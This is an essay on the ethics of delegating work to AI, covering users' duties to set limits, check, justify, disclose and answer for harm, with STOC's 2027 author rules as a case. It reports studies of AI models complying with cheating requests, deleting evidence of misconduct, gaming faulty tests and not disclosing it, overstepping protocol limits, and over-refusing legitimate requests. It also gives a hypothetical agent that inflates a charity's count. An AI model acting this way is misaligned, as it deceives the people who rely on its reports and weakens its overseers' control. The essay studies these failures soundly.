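The last figure needs some care because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have been honest about 14 per cent of the time. But far more than a seventh of participants chose the profit end, and the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead. Some participants may not have noticed that the machine could raise profit only by lying. That is not reassuring, because they would have noticed if they had had to write the lie down. Such an oversight does not explain the drop to 75 per cent under explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected.

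In the next study, 390 people wrote instructions in plain language for both a machine and a human. The participants said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for machines and those for humans. A later study, in which participants reported earnings for a tax that went to the Red Cross, did find a small difference. Köbis and colleagues report that, on average, people intended machines to declare 82.9 per cent of the income and humans to declare 85.0 per cent.

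Humans and machines differed much more in how they responded. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, humans complied with 42 per cent of fully dishonest requests in the die-roll task and 26 per cent in the tax task, although they could earn a bonus by complying. GPT-4 complied with 93 and 61 per cent. So someone who asks another person to cheat is probably more likely to be refused than someone who asks a machine of that generation.

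The researchers also tested warnings. A general reminder about fairness and integrity helped less than an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions. Such a ban works only if someone has anticipated that particular form of cheating.

People may also use AI to feel less responsible for a choice they make themselves. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman let participants divide $10 between themselves and a stranger. Participants could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by telling the stranger a payment code, although this made the experiment take much longer. About 35 per cent did so, and they gave significantly less than the others. People with a more generous disposition were more likely to involve ChatGPT, seemingly because those who care about fairness have more use for an excuse. This counts against the explanation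 that the participants who involved it were meaner to begin with.

### Newer models

The models in the cheating experiments are now old, and the behavior of later ones varies widely. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) tested 16 models in January 2026 on a story in which a chief executive has hurt an employee who discovered fraud and tells the AI to delete the employee's messages, including a call for help. Twelve models deleted the messages in at least half of their ten runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 never did, and GPT-5.2 tried to get help every time. GPT-4.1, an earlier OpenAI model, deleted the messages every time.

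By November 2026, the best models had become much harder to push into wrongdoing. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), frontier models passed at least 93 per cent of tests that checked whether they would resist unsafe pressure and report misconduct. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, resisted unsafe pressure in 75 per cent of tests.

AI models still cheat in other ways. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes coding tasks that 44 model versions could not complete honestly, because a test conflicted with the task. Without being asked to cheat, the models did so in 64 per cent of 2,640 attempts, mostly by writing code to satisfy the faulty test. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, cheated in 80 per cent of its attempts, and Claude Opus 5, released a month later, in under 2 per cent.

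Models can also refuse when they should help. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), when users asked for help getting round rules set by an authority with no right to impose them, Claude Opus 4.6 helped 54 per cent of the time and the reasoning version of GPT-5.4 only 17 per cent. Users therefore can't rely on a model's compliance or refusal to judge whether a request is acceptable. None of these tests repeats the die-roll experiment, so they don't show how often people would now get away with setting the dial to profit.

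### Saying what you want

Suppose Hana runs a debt-advice charity, and a foundation will fund it for another year if it has helped at least 500 people. She asks an AI agent to write the annual report and make sure the charity reaches the target. The charity advised 430 people, 70 of whom came twice. The agent counts visits and reports that the charity helped 500 people.

If Hana had typed "count anyone who came twice as two people", she would have seen that she was asking for a lie. This suggests that people have a duty not to use vague instructions to get what it would be wrong to ask for explicitly. The duty applies whenever Hana can foresee that the agent may act dishonestly, whether or not she hopes it will. The foundation is owed an honest count even if she leaves the method to the agent.

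But people delegate partly to avoid working out the details. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) notes that AI agents have more discretion than older automated systems because they interpret vague instructions. If Hana had to specify every step, she might as well write the report herself. So the duty should be to set limits, not to specify every step. She can leave the wording and layout to the agent, but she has to say what counts as a person helped.

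People still need to check an AI's work after giving it clear instructions, because nobody can foresee every bad way it might carry out a task, and even explicit limits sometimes fail. In one test in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates*, a surgeon asked the AI to shock a patient who had a guide wire in a vein. Three leading models refused, but in 89 per cent of their runs they then ordered the wire pulled out so that they could give the shock, even though the team's protocol also forbade removing the wire.

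### Checking in proportion to the stakes

How much checking Hana owes depends on what could go wrong. Roughly, a check is worth making if

p × d × h > c

where p is the chance of a serious error, d is the chance that the check would find it, h is the harm the error would do, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose one report in 20 contains a serious error, comparing it with the charity's register finds 80 per cent of such errors, and an error would send £20,000 to the wrong charity. The check then prevents £800 of expected harm (0.05 × 0.8 × £20,000). If it takes £50 worth of Hana's time, she should do it. For a newsletter in which an error would do £100 of harm, the same check would prevent only £4, and she can skip it.

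Hana pays for the checking, but most of the harm would fall on others. If she counted only her own embarrassment, say £500, checking would seem to be worth £20 and she wouldn't bother. Checking is therefore a duty to other people as well as good sense. But she shouldn't decide by the formula alone, because the person harmed might never recover from the loss.

An agent's own summary is a poor check on its work. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), three models cheated in 264 attempts at impossible coding tasks and clearly explained the problem to the user in only 72 of them. A user who relied on a clear warning would have missed the cheating in the other 192. The newest Claude models in *Criminal Career Patterns* disclosed the conflict in more than 90 per cent of attempts, so summaries from some models are more reliable than those from others. But few users know how reliable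 their particular model is, which they would need to know to judge how far to trust its summary.

Checking is hardest when the user doesn't understand the work. Suppose Hana has an AI translate a leaflet about bankruptcy into Somali, which she can't read. She can pay a Somali speaker to read it, or at least try the AI on leaflets that already have a good translation and compare the results. In mathematics, a program can verify a proof written in a formal language, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem the mathematician meant to prove.

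Sometimes none of this is possible. If a Somali speaker comes in an hour before a court deadline and no interpreter is free, a machine translation with a clear warning is better than no advice. When Hana can't check a result, she owes it to the people who rely on it to make clear that no one has checked it. If an error would do serious harm and waiting would do little, she should wait.

### Being able to defend the result

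If the foundation asks Hana how she arrived at a figure, it isn't enough for her to say that the AI produced it. Mühlhoff argues that people should use a language model only if they can justify the result. If we treat justification as a duty to the people affected instead, the requirement can be more flexible, because they aren't always entitled to the same kind of justification.

Sometimes a good track record is enough to justify relying on an AI, as it is for a drug that nobody fully understands. Hana can defend an AI forecast of next year's demand by showing how accurate its earlier forecasts were. But a track record isn't enough when people are entitled to her own judgment. If she dismisses an adviser because a program rated him poorly, he can demand her reasons, and the program's track record is not a reason specific to him.

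In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) applies a similar test to peer review. A reviewer may use a criticism that an AI wrote if she has assessed it independently, agrees with it and can defend it from her own understanding of the paper. Otherwise, Ye calls the judgment "unowned", because nobody accountable is ready to vouch for it.

A clever reviewer could learn to defend almost any criticism after the fact, so being able to defend a judgment doesn't prove she made it carefully. The test still helps the paper's author, because when a reviewer can defend her criticism, he can challenge it and she can withdraw it if she turns out to be wrong.

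People may also have duties to themselves. In *Thinking for Yourself*, Lanzing, Nys and Smits draw on Kant's view that people should respect and develop their own reason, and worry about those who use AI to decide whom to vote for or what to look for in a partner. They also accept that using AI well may strengthen people's thinking. Such duties can also matter to others, since an adviser who lets her own understanding fade will be less help to a client when the AI is wrong.

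### Disclosing the use of AI

Hana doesn't have to tell the foundation that an AI drafted the report if she has checked the figures. The foundation relies on the charity's records, so it doesn't matter who worded the report. But when Hana gives a reference for a former employee, the new employer wants to know what she thinks of him. If an AI wrote the assessment from his CV, she would mislead the employer by signing it without saying so. The duty to disclose AI use is therefore strongest when others rely on the user's own judgment and would rely on it less if they knew an AI was involved.

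Disclosure doesn't fix every problem. If Hana added that an AI had written the assessment and she didn't know whether it was accurate, she would be honest, but the employer would still have no reference. Ye makes the general point that disclosure can reveal that someone used AI, but not whether anyone understands and endorses the result. A reviewer who used AI only to tidy up her grammar and one who never read the paper could both write, "I used AI for this review."

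Ye also worries that people who are honest about using AI are penalised for it. Ye cites a study of Chinese newsrooms in which journalists widely used AI to draft, summarise and translate, but were reluctant to tell colleagues, who might think them lazy. As a result, they couldn't work out together which uses were acceptable. Ye wants workers to be able to describe what the AI did without automatically losing credit.

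A journalist doesn't owe her colleagues a list of every prompt, and if her employer punishes all use of AI, she has a reason to disclose no more than she must. But that doesn't excuse her if she lets an AI choose the angle of a story and passes it off as her own reporting. Her readers and her editor rely on her for that judgment, and it isn't their fault that the newsroom treats disclosure unfairly.

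### Answering for harm without fault

Now suppose Hana gives clear instructions and checks the report carefully, but an undetectable fault in the register has added 80 people who never came. The charity gets the grant, and another charity that deserved it has to close. Hana doesn't deserve blame, but on Kiener's view of answerability, she must still explain herself to the other charity, because she contributed to the harm and had a duty to guard against false figures.

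Kiener also argues that people can make themselves answerable when they otherwise wouldn't be. He compares this to promising and consenting, where people change what someone owes or may do just by communicating that they intend to. Philosophers call this kind of ability a normative power.

Champagne and Tonkens proposed that a military commander could accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do under her command. Kiener replies that blame requires fault. If the commander is not at fault, her declaration can't make blame appropriate, just as people can't make themselves worthy of hatred by announcing that they are. If she is at fault, she deserves blame with or without the declaration. That seems right, and it is why Kiener's own proposal covers only answerability.

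Kiener's main argument builds on the philosopher David Owens's account of promises. Owens thinks promises bind because people have an interest in controlling what others owe them, and the person who receives a promise can insist on it or waive it. Kiener thinks victims have a similar interest in someone owing them an explanation. When someone owes the explanation, rather than offering it as a kindness, the victim can demand it or let the matter go, and so has a say in what happens next.

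According to Kiener, only people involved in developing or using the AI can take responsibility in this way, since an apology from a stranger would be meaningless or even insulting. Taking responsibility is usually optional, but he thinks it can become a duty if the harm is severe and nobody else could meaningfully step forward. An organisation can also make it a condition of a job.

One objection is that anyone who can give the victim a needed explanation may already have a duty to do so, in which case taking responsibility adds nothing. Kiener replies that even if friendship already requires you to help a friend move house, promising to help makes the duty more definite. He adds that the victim's need alone can't make an apology fitting, because people apologise for what they are responsible for.

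For most users, this power will probably matter less than Kiener's argument suggests, because someone who hands a task to AI usually contributes to the result and already has a duty to guard against obvious harms. The power is more useful when many people are answerable. If Hana, the foundation and the makers of both programs could each refer the other charity to someone else, Hana can end that by saying she will answer. But she can't explain a fault in software she has never been able to inspect, so her offer is much more useful if the software's maker has to give her the facts.

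### STOC's rules for authors

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has turned several of these duties into rules for its 2027 meeting. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier for people to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. The committee fears a surge in papers, more mediocre work, and talks by speakers who can't answer basic questions.

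STOC's *Call for Papers* allows authors to use AI, but requires every listed author to be human and holds authors fully responsible for the contents. They must disclose substantive use of AI, but not minor copy-editing of their own text. Their names and papers are public, and nobody may appear on more than five submissions. For each paper, at least one author must record a video of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the results and the ideas behind the proofs. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides but require the author to appear on screen and give the talk themselves.

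AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, relies more on disclosure. Every submission must include a statement about the authors' use of generative AI, even if they didn't use any. Authors who understand their paper and authors who don't could truthfully submit the same statement. The video can show whether authors understand their paper, so it comes close to what Ye calls a judgment ownership checkpoint, a point where someone must be able to explain a judgment and take responsibility for it.

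An author could pass the video test by memorising a script that an AI wrote, and nobody can interrupt a recording to ask why a step works. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), thinks viewers could easily spot such a script. He worries more about authors who aren't native English speakers and about reviewers' unconscious biases. His worry is more serious because STOC lets reviewers reject a paper solely for a poor talk, though it ignores production quality. A rule meant for people who don't understand their own work could exclude a good author who speaks English badly.

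Reviewers also don't have to watch the videos. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. At 25 minutes each, the videos would last about 694 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. That is feasible, but if most videos go unwatched, the rule works mainly by making each paper more trouble to submit. Ten-minute author calls for 100 randomly chosen papers would take less than 17 hours in total and be much harder to fake.

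The video rule makes more sense as a duty to the audience at STOC than as a test of the mathematics. Hana's foundation can't see her register and has to trust her, but any trained reader can check a published proof. A correct proof that no author understands still contributes to mathematics, and it would be a loss if nobody published it. Authors can post such a proof on arXiv without presenting it at STOC, where other researchers come to hear them and ask questions.

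The five-paper limit helps authors meet their duty to check their work, since few people could properly check 20 papers in a year. Like arXiv's cap, it applies to careful authors too. Fortnow notes that it may hurt students whose adviser is on many papers. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules. The limit has therefore not kept numbers low, though they might have been even higher without it.

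### Whether users are the wrong people to burden

Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, object to making individual use of AI a moral issue. They think this draws attention away from companies and governments, as talk of personal carbon footprints did with climate change. One of their examples is the notice under ChatGPT's answers telling people to check important information. It leaves users to deal with errors the company knows its product will make, while the product's confident tone discourages them from checking.

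They accept that users have some duties and that courts rightly penalised lawyers who cited cases that AI had made up. But they claim that because the public has limited attention, blaming users crowds out political action in practice. They base this on studies of the climate debate, but it may well hold for AI too, since Meier and colleagues found that people who blamed one party more blamed the other less.

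The objection is strongest for harms that a single user can hardly affect, such as the electricity that data centres use. Asking people to save power by not thanking chatbots is a distraction. Hana's duties are different because she owes them to particular people who rely on her. If she sends the foundation a false figure, regulating AI companies next year won't correct it.

Having a duty to check an AI's work can also give users a stronger claim against the company that makes it. Suppose a million people each spend ten minutes a week tracing an AI's figures back to their sources, or about 167,000 hours a week in total. If the company could link each figure to its source with 5,000 hours of work, it has no good excuse for leaving the job to users. They can make this argument only because someone has to do the checking. Until the company acts, users still owe these checks to the people the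 errors would harm, but they can reasonably resent having to make them.

### What a system lets its users do

In the die-roll experiments, people were far less honest with the dial than with explicit rules, which shows how much design can matter. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy for users to claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret their instructions. They also suggest always giving people the option to do the task themselves, perhaps as the default. After trying both delegating the task and doing it themselves, 74 per cent of participants in the plain-language studies said they would rather do it themselves in future.

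Whoever designs or buys a system can affect each of a user's duties.

| Duty | Easier to meet when | Hard or impossible to meet when |
|---|---|---|
| Say what you want | The system asks for limits as well as a goal | The only control is a dial marked "profit" |
| Check | Each figure links to the record behind it | The user can't open the records or has no time |
| Defend the result | The user can question and change a draft before signing | The supplier keeps the method secret |
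| Disclose | The employer has said which uses it accepts | The employer punishes every use it hears about |
| Answer for harm | Logs show what the AI did and on whose instructions | The supplier won't share the logs |

Suppose the foundation employs Idris to approve AI summaries of charities' reports, and his manager expects 60 a day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves eight minutes for each. If a proper check takes half an hour, Idris can check only 16 a day. He can't have a duty to check all 60, but he has a duty not to sign the other 44 as if he had checked them. He should tell his manager that he can't check them all, start with the summaries where an error would do the most harm, and mark the rest as unchecked.

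If the manager insists on 60 signatures, most of the fault for any missed error is hers, because she could have worked out from the quota alone that most of the checks would never happen. Idris would still be misleading the charities if he signed, though he would be less to blame if he would lose his job by refusing. If an inquiry found his signature on a false summary and looked no further, it would make him a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a failure he had little control over.
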